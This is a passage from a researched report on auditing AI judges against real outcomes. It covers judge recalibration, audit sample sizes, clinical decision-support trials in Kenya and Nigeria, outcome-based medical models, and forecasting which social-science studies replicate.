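The method then converts every score with the curve, averages the results for each system, and adds the average remaining error on the labelled cases. It calculates each case's error with a curve fitted to other cases, so that the case's own label doesn't make the fit look better than it is. It also refits the curve on up to 2,000 random resamples of the data to measure how much the estimate varies. Intervals that treated the curve as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, compared with about 95% with the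 refitting.

Under this method, the analyst audits the curve before using it on a new system. The analyst gets the better measure for about 50 to 200 of that system's answers and tests whether the curve's average error is zero. If it isn't, the analyst either refits the curve with the new system's labels or does not report a success rate for that system.

The trial used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Three of the five systems were variants of one Llama model, the fourth was a larger Llama model, and the fifth gave deliberately poor and confusing answers. The 99% accuracy with labels on 5% of answers comes from the largest sample, so the 94% average is a better guide to what a new user might get. At that setting, the method cost about a fourteenth as much as labelling everything. The system that gave deliberately poor answers failed the audit because its real quality was 0.31 lower than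 the curve predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, though it still ranked last.

The trial used GPT-5's ratings of every answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, as the better measure. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model from the same company. The trial therefore shows that a few hundred ratings from a strong model can correct a weak model's. It doesn't show that either model's ratings predict real-world outcomes, and it would not have detected a fault that both models share.

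A smaller experiment on programming problems had a more reliable reference, because it used unit tests to check whether the code worked. When at least 10% of answers had labels, recalibration cut the error by 32% to 84% for systems that passed the audit. GPT-4o-mini, judging its own code, failed the audit because its corrected scores were still 6.5 points too high. Unit tests run in seconds, so this experiment involved no outcome delay either.

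Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, with the older sensitivity-and-specificity correction on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. With a representative labelled sample, their method had a typical error of 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the correction, partly because a pass-or-fail judge doesn't record the difference between a narrow pass and a clear one. When they made the labelled sample unrepresentative, with 30% positive cases instead of about 51%, their method's estimate was 14 points too low, while the correction stayed within 0.7 points. A hospital that phones patients at random would do better with Causal Judge Evaluation. A hospital whose known outcomes come from an unusually good or bad group might be safer with the older correction, if it trusts the judge's error rates.

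The audit checks only the average, so a curve can pass even if it predicts outcomes that are too good for older patients and too bad for younger ones. In the hospital, the audit also needs outcomes from patients who received the new assistant's advice, which means waiting until 90 days after the last of them goes home.

### Whether recalibration carries over to new material

A correction learned where outcomes arrive quickly would avoid much of this wait if it also worked where they arrive slowly. Afrin and Shihab tested something close to this in a September 2026 study. They asked 13 judges for the probability that each answer was correct, in eight domains that included school mathematics, summarising and writing code. They then fitted a correction in one domain and tried it in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and pair of domains. None of the labels were delayed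 outcomes, and most came from fixed rules such as matching a number or running the code.

The main corrections they compared work on odds. Temperature scaling uses a single number to move all the scores towards or away from 50%. A temperature of 2, for instance, replaces odds of 9 to 1 with their square root, 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%. Platt scaling adds a second number that moves all the scores up or down.

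The researchers measured quality with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In the main set of 448 combinations, which used eight small judges, the average score before correction was 0.414, so on average the judges would have done better by answering 50% every time.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
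|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling fitted on the old domain did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 new labels. The two approaches differ in both the method and the source of the labels. For temperature scaling alone, new labels reduce the rate only from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Platt scaling benefits far more from new labels, probably because without them its intercept, which shifts all the scores up or down, reflects how often answers were correct in the old domain.

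Borrowed corrections worked less well for stronger judges. For four larger open models, borrowed Platt scaling made the Brier score worse on average and in 55% of cases. It also made the average score worse for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, while Platt scaling on 16 new labels improved it. One frontier judge and 40 questions per domain are too few to establish a trend, and Afrin and Shihab call the pattern suggestive.

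The difference in accuracy between the two domains was only weakly correlated with the harm from a borrowed correction. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The researchers also devised a formal test that rejects a borrowed correction when its error must be too large. In simulations, even with 1,024 labels, it caught only 13% of bad corrections. They conclude that 16 labels are better used to make a new correction than to test an old one.

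They also prove that no method can guarantee good probabilities in a new domain without either labels from that domain or further assumptions. For example, two domains could have questions and scores that look identical, but with 25% of answers correct in one and 75% in the other. Any method would have to give the same probability for both, so it would be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them. A hospital that starts giving discharge advice to a new kind of patient faces this problem until it has outcomes for those patients, or a good reason to believe that scores relate to outcomes as they did before.

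A correction that improves the probabilities can still lead to worse decisions. When the researchers accepted every answer with a score of at least 50%, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share accepted from 74% to 37%. The penalty for the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728, on a scale where leaving an answer undecided counted as 0.5. Anyone who recalibrates a judge should therefore revisit the cut-offs that staff use with it.

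A judge's reliability can also vary within a single task. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use features such as a text's length and readability to predict which of ten judges will agree with human experts on it, and give those judges more weight. The combined scores matched the experts' rankings more closely than the scores of any single judge or a fixed panel. The method could in principle learn from outcomes instead of expert judgments, but it would need enough outcomes for each kind of text.

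### How many outcomes an audit needs

Sixteen labels can be very informative when a rule can determine with certainty whether an answer is right. Readmissions provide much less information, because most patients stay well regardless of the advice they get, and some return even when the advice was good. A hospital that audited a new assistant with 200 patients, the upper end of the range suggested for Causal Judge Evaluation, would miss a rise in readmissions from 10% to 14% about half the time.

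The standard calculation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. Detecting a difference between readmission rates of 10% and 9% then takes about 13,500 patients per group. A hospital that discharges 2,000 patients a month, split evenly between the groups, needs about 13.5 months to reach that number.

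| Readmission rates compared | Patients per group | Months of discharges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 0.4 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 3.2 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 | 13.5 |

The last patient's record takes another 90 days to complete, so comparing 10% with 9% takes about 16.5 months. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. The calculation also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. If wards share nurses or a flu outbreak, the comparison would need more patients.

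How long an audit takes therefore depends heavily on the question. In the first example, where readmission rates are 7% for high-scoring advice and 13% for low-scoring advice, about 390 patients per group are enough to show that the judge ranks advice better than chance. Choosing between two good assistants whose patients are readmitted at rates of 10% and 9% takes about 35 times as many.

The better the judge's scores predict the outcome, the more they can shorten the comparison. Scores that account for 1% of the variation in who returns, as in the phone survey, reduce the 13,500 patients needed in each group by about 135, or around four days of discharges. To halve the number of patients, the scores would have to account for half of that variation.

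## Checks against patient outcomes

The closest thing to an audit of a clinical AI judge comes from studies at clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, where a language model advised health workers. In both countries, physicians rated the workers' notes or care plans, and researchers had firmer evidence to compare with the ratings. Both studies mainly test human reviewers, but developers build AI judges to imitate such reviewers. A judge that imitated them perfectly would also reproduce any gap between their ratings and patients' health.

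### A randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, typed their notes into the usual electronic record. For 52 randomly chosen officers, a tool called AI Consult sent the notes to GPT-4o, which returned advice and a colour: green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Another 51 officers worked without the tool.

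The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or came to harm. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six reviewed each event. Missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions also counted as failures, so the outcome includes some expert opinion.

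The same panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits and clearly preferred those written with AI help. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

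The raw figures therefore make the AI group look slightly worse, while the adjusted figure makes it look better. The likeliest reason is that the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and each officer brought in many patients from the same few places. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a comparison:

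| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI help is associated with fewer failures in each clinic but more overall, because most of the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the AI group in 14 of the 16 clinics, but each estimate was very uncertain.

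The result was not statistically significant, but a modest benefit is still possible, though a very large one is unlikely. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it had little chance of confirming a fall of a quarter.

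Hospital admissions and deaths would be more objective measures, but they are rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. The researchers cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives a similar number, about 110,000 patients across both groups to detect a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, before adjusting for patients who share an officer. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, puts the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, enrolling 100,000 would take nearly two and a half years, even though each patient's outcome takes only two weeks.

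The paper appeared on 26 June 2026, more than 11 months after enrolment ended on 16 July 2025. Only the first two weeks of that gap were spent waiting for patient outcomes. The tool ran on a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers advise treating the results as a benchmark for that time, since newer models would probably do better.

### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The notes may have improved more than the care. The panel could judge only what officers wrote, and officers could copy parts of the AI's advice straight into the record. A reviewer might therefore credit a visit for a thorough plan even if little of it reached the patient.

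Other results fit this explanation without proving it. The researchers found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in whether they started treatment for high blood pressure, but the uncertainty was wide. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. But spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, so the tool probably changed some decisions as well as the wording of notes. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

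Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those visits and partly in another 57%. Patient outcomes depend partly on whether officers act on the advice, so a judge might correctly rate advice as good and still predict little about the patient.

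A two-week follow-up is long enough to see whether a fever went away, but too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure. If the AI mainly improved care for slow diseases, the physicians' ratings could be right even though the improvement might not show up in the 14-day outcome.

### What AI judges added in the same clinics

Penda had tried the tool on more patients shortly before the trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda again gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, this time dividing them within each clinic. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

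A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without the tool said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 61% of patients never answered the call, so the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

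Both studies are compatible with a small benefit. Korom and colleagues put Penda's caseload at 400,000 visits a year. If the trial's best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 visits were right and held across all those visits, the tool would prevent 2,000 failures a year. That benefit would be well worth having, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

The earlier study also shows what happens when a judge takes over the physicians' job. The researchers gave two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as the physicians and had them rate the visits:

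| Fewer errors in the AI group | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The judges did well by the usual standard, agreement with physicians. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether a visit contained a history-taking error slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.28 versus 0.26). But its estimate of the reduction in treatment errors was about 1.7 times the physicians'.

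Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians in the AI group had been revising their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and two related models then graded the result. Penda had also encouraged them to aim for the model's approval. It tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, told each clinician how they ranked, and praised those who did well. That share fell from 35–40% to about 20% in the AI group but stayed near 40% in the other group, where the tool ran silently. The pressure on the clinicians resembles the pressure that leads to overoptimisation, although nobody trained a model on these scores.

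A more favourable explanation is that the judge may have been more consistent than the physicians, who agreed with one another only modestly. Random mistakes blur the difference between two groups, so a more consistent rater would find a larger difference even if it had no bias towards AI-assisted notes. Settling which explanation is right would take patient outcomes, not agreement with physicians, and the phone calls were too few and too imprecise for that.

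The researchers compared one type of expert rating directly with what patients did next, and worse ratings went with better results on this measure. Of the patients who received medicines that a physician rated inappropriate, 7.9% went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues think patients were content when they got the medicines they felt they needed, whether or not they needed them. Many of the unnecessary medicines may also have gone to people with minor illnesses who would have recovered anyway. Under either explanation, a developer who recalibrated a judge against this outcome would teach it to favour unnecessary prescriptions.

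Penda's staff filed five safety reports of harm or near misses in the group without the tool. In three of them, the tool, running silently, had raised red alerts that might have prevented the problem. That is only one more than would be expected from any five visits in that group, since about 40% of its visits ended with an unresolved red alert.

### Two sets of physicians in Nigeria

The Kenyan panels knew the patients only from their notes. In a study of 660 patients at two clinics in the city of Kano, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) added reviewers who had examined the patients. Their working paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, has not been peer reviewed.

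Each patient first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback on it from a language model, and wrote a revised plan. The patient then saw a physician, who assessed them independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. Because both plans concerned the same patient and consultation, differences between patients couldn't distort the comparison.

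Three physicians from a university and its teaching hospital also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, and two of them read each case. They had the written notes and test results but had never met the patients. The researchers had picked cases in which the on-site physician saw a large potential harm in the first plan or a large change between the two plans, so the 59 don't represent the full group.

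| Source of the verdict | Effect of the AI feedback |
|---|---|
| Health workers | Helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians, 59 selected patients | Plans with any error fell by 15.8 points |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Fell by 3.6 points, not significant |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Fell by 0.9 points, not significant |
| GPT-5, 450 patients | Plans that could cause short-term harm fell by 1.1 points, not significant |

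Chance could account for much of the gap between the two sets of physicians (15.8 versus 3.6 points), because each estimate for the 59 patients has a standard error of between four and five points. The physicians differed more on which plan would do less harm. The academics favoured the AI-assisted plan by 25 points, while the on-site physicians slightly favoured the other plan.

They also disagreed about individual plans. On whether a plan could cause short-term harm, the kappa between the on-site physician and an academic was at most 0.06, barely better than chance. For long-term harm it was about 0.3. Two judges trained to imitate these two groups would therefore score many plans differently, yet both could be reported as matching medical experts well.

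A manual review traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback led health workers to do more for these patients, and the academics saw more value in the extra care than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about long-term risks, or that the on-site physicians, having met the patients, doubted that the treatment would work. Lowering blood pressure helps mostly by preventing strokes and heart attacks years later, so outcomes that could settle the disagreement would arrive very late.

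GPT-5 agreed with the on-site physicians that the feedback made no clear difference, but it rated the plans far more harshly. It judged that 96% of the original plans could cause short-term harm and 57% could cause long-term harm, compared with 52% and 9% for the physicians. Its agreement about the feedback is weak evidence that it can compare plans well, because a judge that finds fault with nearly every plan can rarely rate one above another. Its ratings would also badly mislead a clinic that treated them as actual risks.

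### What the laboratory tests showed

The researchers had a more objective check for three common conditions: malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. They offered tests to patients with relevant symptoms, even when nobody had ordered one, and completed most of the tests within two days. They could then see which patients had each condition and whether the health worker's plan would have found it.

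With AI feedback, the share of patients for whom health workers ordered a malaria test that would have come back negative fell from 52% to 48%. But they ordered more unproductive tests for the other two conditions. The feedback led them to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive, although 11% of patients in the wider screening had anaemia. They also added 15 urine tests, of which one was positive. The number of missed cases barely changed for any of the three conditions, and the share of patients whose planned treatment was wrong for their test result also barely changed.

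Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify whether each suggested change would bring the plan closer to the on-site physician's. About 53% would have, compared with 58% of the changes that health workers accepted. The health workers were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing useful changes, and their enthusiasm for the feedback was a poor guide to its quality.

A positive urine test shows that a patient probably has an infection, but not whether they would have recovered sooner under one plan than the other. Health outcomes couldn't have shown this either in this study because, for ethical reasons, every patient received the physician's treatment rather than the one the health worker planned. Laboratory tests are a useful intermediate check because their results arrive quickly and don't depend on how well someone writes, but they cover only part of what makes a care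 plan good.

### Heart scans and deaths already on record

In a study of heart scans, researchers could use deaths to decide between a model and experts. HealthDay (2026) reports that George Joy and colleagues analysed MRI scans from 27,382 patients with 5.6 years of follow-up, in a paper published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They compared a deep-learning model's measurements of ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, with those of expert clinicians, who had outlined the chamber on the scans.

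The model's measurement predicted deaths better than the clinicians' measurement did. The researchers compared them using the C-index, which is the share of pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner also had the measurement that indicated higher risk. The model's C-index was 0.033 higher, which means it ranked 33 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. After adjustment for age and sex, the advantage shrank to 0.004, or four pairs in 1,000. Adding the model's measurement to a prediction based on the clinicians' measurement also helped much more than doing the reverse.

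This model measures a heart rather than scoring another model's output, so it isn't a judge, but judges need the same kind of comparison. If the researchers had tested the model only on agreement with clinicians, they would have counted every departure from the clinicians' outline as an error, including those that improved the prediction.

They could also make the comparison without waiting 5.6 years, because the scans and deaths were already on record. Anyone who builds a better model next year can test it on the same scans within days. A judge of discharge advice can use old records this way only for advice that patients received.

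The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the clinicians. If doctors used the clinicians' measurements to choose treatments that worked, those measurements would look less predictive than they were, as would any risk score that staff act on. HealthDay doesn't report whether the researchers allowed for this, and an advantage of 0.004 is small enough for it to matter.

### Scoring the story after it has ended

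Counting deaths misses much of what matters to patients. One survivor of an illness may go home well while another needs dialysis for life. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to capture such differences by having a language model read the summaries doctors write when patients leave hospital.

The study covered 25,370 intensive-care stays for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a hospital in Boston. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each summary from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 were for patients who died, 3 was for survival with severe lasting damage, and 4 and 5 were for better recoveries. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another, with weighted kappas of 0.91 and 0.92.

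The researchers then used these scores to train a separate reward model that never sees the summary. It looks at the patient's vital signs, test results and treatment in four-hour steps, from a day before the sepsis diagnosis to two days after it, and gives each step a reward. The rewards for a stay add up to a total, R. For two patients, i and j, the reward model estimates the chance that i had the better course as

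P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If patient i's total is one point higher, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the step rewards until patients with better summary scores tend to have higher totals. It gives more weight to pairs whose scores are far apart and to summaries that describe the sepsis treatment in detail.

The totals tracked recovery, correlating at 0.48 with the number of days a patient spent alive and off organ support in the first week, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival. They correlated at −0.57 with death. When the researchers shuffled the summary scores among patients and trained again, both correlations were close to zero.

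Part of this success is circular. A discharge summary usually states whether the patient died and where a survivor went next, and the scoring instructions depend on those facts, so the language model was reading the outcome rather than predicting it. This also helps explain why it agreed with clinicians so much more closely than raters did in Kenya and Nigeria, where the notes were written early in the patient's care. More interestingly, the reward model recovered some of the same ranking from only the first few days of measurements and treatments. It can therefore give an early signal of a late outcome, although Tan and colleagues needed thousands of completed stays to build it.

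They then used these rewards to train a treatment policy, a program that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Patients whose doctors departed further from the policy had worse outcomes, with 0.84 fewer days off organ support for each standard deviation of extra distance. The pattern also held, though more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

An association between departures from the policy and worse outcomes doesn't show that following the policy would have helped anyone. If doctors give higher doses to patients who are getting worse, those patients' treatment will differ more from a cautious policy and they will also do badly, whether or not the policy is good. The researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of how sick patients were at the start, but these don't capture later deterioration. They describe their results as associations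 and acknowledge that such confounding may remain.

### The case for outcome data, and its main difficulty

*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that medical AI as a whole neglects this kind of data. It tabulates the training data of about 20 medical models. The large language models were trained on web pages, exam questions, journal articles and guidelines, and some also on notes and scans from real patients. Only a few much smaller models, which read sequences of coded events from health records instead of text, were trained on records that link patients' treatments to their later outcomes.

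Kaul and Khurshid compare this with the way doctors learn. In the United States, physicians typically spend as long in residency, where they see what treatments do to patients, as in medical school. They also compare it with the 1990s, when medicine came to rely less on individual experts' opinions and stand-ins such as blood measurements, and more on results such as deaths from heart disease. They argue that a field that treats expert opinion as the truth will struggle to produce, or even recognise, a system better than any expert. The heart-scan study is a small example of how outcomes can reveal such an improvement. Kaul and Khurshid want medical AI eventually to help write clinical guidelines as well as read them.

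One objection to using treatment records is that they are confounded, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome. If a drug helps everyone but doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients, those who receive it can die more often than those who don't, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the two Kenyan clinics. A judge recalibrated on such records could learn to mark down advice to use the drug. Expert opinion has its faults, but experts at least know that sicker patients get stronger treatment.

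Kaul and Khurshid propose using data from randomised experiments as well as ordinary records. Randomisation removes this problem for whatever the researchers randomised, but trials are expensive and researchers can answer only a few questions with each one. The Kenyan trial, for instance, can show the effect of giving officers the tool, but not, by itself, whether a better-rated note leads to a healthier patient, because nobody assigned good and bad notes at random.

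Agweyu and colleagues may still make the first sizeable audit of this kind possible. Within a year of publication, they plan to release the officers' notes, the AI's advice and colours, the patients' outcomes and the physicians' ratings of the 2,000 reviewed visits, with identifying details removed. Anyone could then check whether visits with higher ratings had fewer treatment failures, and could run a new judge on the same notes. But if failures were as common in the reviewed visits as in the rest, there would be only about 42 of them, enough to estimate the AUROC to within about 0.09 either way. The audit might therefore be unable to distinguish a judge with a true AUROC of 0.58, as in the invented hospital, from guessing.

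## Checks against replications and completed research

For a judge that scores research, the outcome can be a replication, in which other researchers test the same claim on data that the original study didn't use. The largest recent set of replication results comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme on the social and behavioural sciences funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026.

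### What counts as a replication

A simpler check, known as reproduction, is to re-run the original analysis on the original data. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) give the example of an influential economics paper that linked public debt above 90% of GDP to much slower growth. Researchers who later re-ran the analysis found a spreadsheet error, missing observations and unusual weighting, and correcting these substantially weakened the result. Reproduction needs no new data, but it can't show whether a correctly calculated effect was a fluke of the particular people in the study.

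In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) describe their attempts, for SCORE, to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Under the most common rule, which counts a replication as successful if the new data show a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, 49% of the papers passed. They also applied 12 other rules, and the pass rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

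An invented study with SCORE's median figures shows how the rules can disagree. The original found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and the replication finds one of 0.10 among 545, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.18:

| Rule | SCORE papers that passed | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new data together support the claim | 75% | Passes |
| New data alone show a significant effect in the same direction | 49% | Passes |
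| The original effect lies within the replication's interval | 29% | Fails |

Recalibrating a judge on the second rule would train it to recognise effects that exist, while the third rule would train it to recognise effects as large as the paper claimed. An auditor should choose the rule before seeing the results, just as the hospital should fix its 90-day cut-off in advance.

Replication results also depend partly on luck. SCORE's replications were usually large enough to detect an effect of the original size, but real effects may be smaller. If the true correlation in the invented study is 0.10, a replication with 545 people would fail to detect it about 35% of the time. Even a judge that correctly identified every real effect would then appear to make many mistakes.

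Researchers can also disagree about whether a new study tests the same claim. Tyner and colleagues ask whether a replication of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus should use Obama again or the current president. They warn that a single failed replication doesn't show the original claim was wrong.

### What a quick reanalysis can settle

Language models can already carry out much of a reproduction. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the claim and the data for each of 180 SCORE studies, and had it write and run its own analysis five times. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them. Its average estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in 24% of those studies, and it reached the paper's conclusion in 80%.

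An editor can learn from a mismatch that a published number may not follow from the data, or that the paper doesn't explain the analysis well enough. A match is only weak evidence of what new participants would do. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which summarises SCORE's results, reports that the programme's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. A judge that learned from quick reanalyses would therefore probably learn little about which claims replicate.

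AI agents might also speed up replication. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 SCORE replications that people had already completed. The agents could design and run the analyses but struggled to find new data. About half of the replications had required a new experiment, for which even an agent that searched perfectly would have had to wait for participants.

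### Predicting which studies will replicate

A model could still be useful if it predicted the result before anyone collected the data. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 text-only experiments from Many Labs 2, an earlier replication project. Nine had replicated and five had not.

The researchers had four language models answer each experiment's questions 1,000 times, as if they were participants, then ran the original statistical test on the answers. If the test showed the original effect, they counted this as a prediction that the study would replicate, without asking the models for a verdict. One experiment asked whether people would travel 20 minutes to save $20 on an item. In both the original study and the replication, people were more willing when the item cost $30 than when it cost $250.

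The headline result was an F1 score of 0.77 from Mistral 7B, a small open model. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were right with the share of real successes that the model found. Mistral gave usable answers for 11 studies, and its scores imply that it was right about eight of them: five of the seven that replicated and three of the four that did not. Predicting success every time would have been right for seven, with an F1 of 0.78.

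Some of the correct predictions of failure may have been accidental. When a model gave nearly the same answer every time, the researchers couldn't calculate an effect, so they counted this as a predicted failure to replicate. The Many Labs 2 results had also been public since 2018, so the models' training data could have included them. The paper demonstrates the method, but is weak evidence that the method predicts replications.

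SCORE provides a more direct comparison between people and machines. Two projects collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, people answered surveys and traded contracts that paid out according to replication results. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. Both projects had a median AUROC of 0.76, and median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. With only 37 results, the margin of error for an accuracy of 73% is about 14 percentage points either way.

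The programme's three AI systems did worse than the human forecasters. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems, designed to predict experts' assessments, matched the spread of those assessments modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. A judge validated only against expert labels can fail in this way. The human forecasts contained information about replications that the systems built to imitate human assessments did not capture. The systems may have learned what experts think of a typical paper in a field but missed the details that made the experts right about particular papers.

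Earlier results were more encouraging. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) describes a simple statistical model that used features such as the original sample size and effect size. It correctly predicted 71% of replications in a preregistered test, close to the accuracy of SCORE's human forecasters. However, after testing prediction markets on 28 replications, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues conclude in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026) that carrying out a replication is much more informative than forecasting its result.

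### Learning from earlier replications

One remedy is to train on replication results instead of expert opinion. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, did this with an artificial market where simple programs trade instead of people. The researchers describe each paper by 41 features, such as its statistics and its authors' records. Each program represents a study from one of 402 past replication attempts and buys contracts on new papers that resemble that study. It bets on success if the study replicated and on failure if it didn't. Training keeps the programs that make money and adds altered copies of them. The final price of a success contract, from 0 to 1, is the estimated chance that the paper will replicate.

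On 30 SCORE claims that the programs had not trained on, every price ended between 0.61 and 0.76. The market therefore predicted that all 30 would replicate, but only 17 did. The average price was 0.67 for claims that replicated and 0.66 for claims that didn't.

The researchers also let people trade alongside the programs. They emphasise that the average error of these mixed markets was usually no higher than that of the programs alone. Across all 30 claims, the average error was about 0.45 for the mixed markets and 0.47 for the programs. But someone who declared every claim certain to replicate would have had an average error of 0.43, so this measure can reward overconfidence. On the 15 claims where people also traded without the programs, the final price was on the correct side of 0.5 for nine claims when people traded alone, eight when the programs traded alone and seven when they traded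 together. These differences are too small to show which is best.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes a larger test, run as a public competition. In the first round, ten teams estimated the chance that each of 132 claims would replicate, given details of the article, the claim and key statistics. They could use language models or any other automated method. No team beat a Brier score of 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The center then released the outcomes as training data for the second round, and every team's best model beat 0.25 on 130 new claims.

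The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The teams' medians come from a later preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, and the artificial market's figures are calculated from its published prices.

| Forecaster | Replications | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Replication Markets | 37 | 73% | 0.76 |
| People, repliCATS | 37 | 68% | 0.76 |
| Artificial market | 30 | 57% | 0.62 |
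| Automated methods, round 1 | 132 | 51% | 0.53 |
| Automated methods, round 2 | 130 | 63% | 0.66 |

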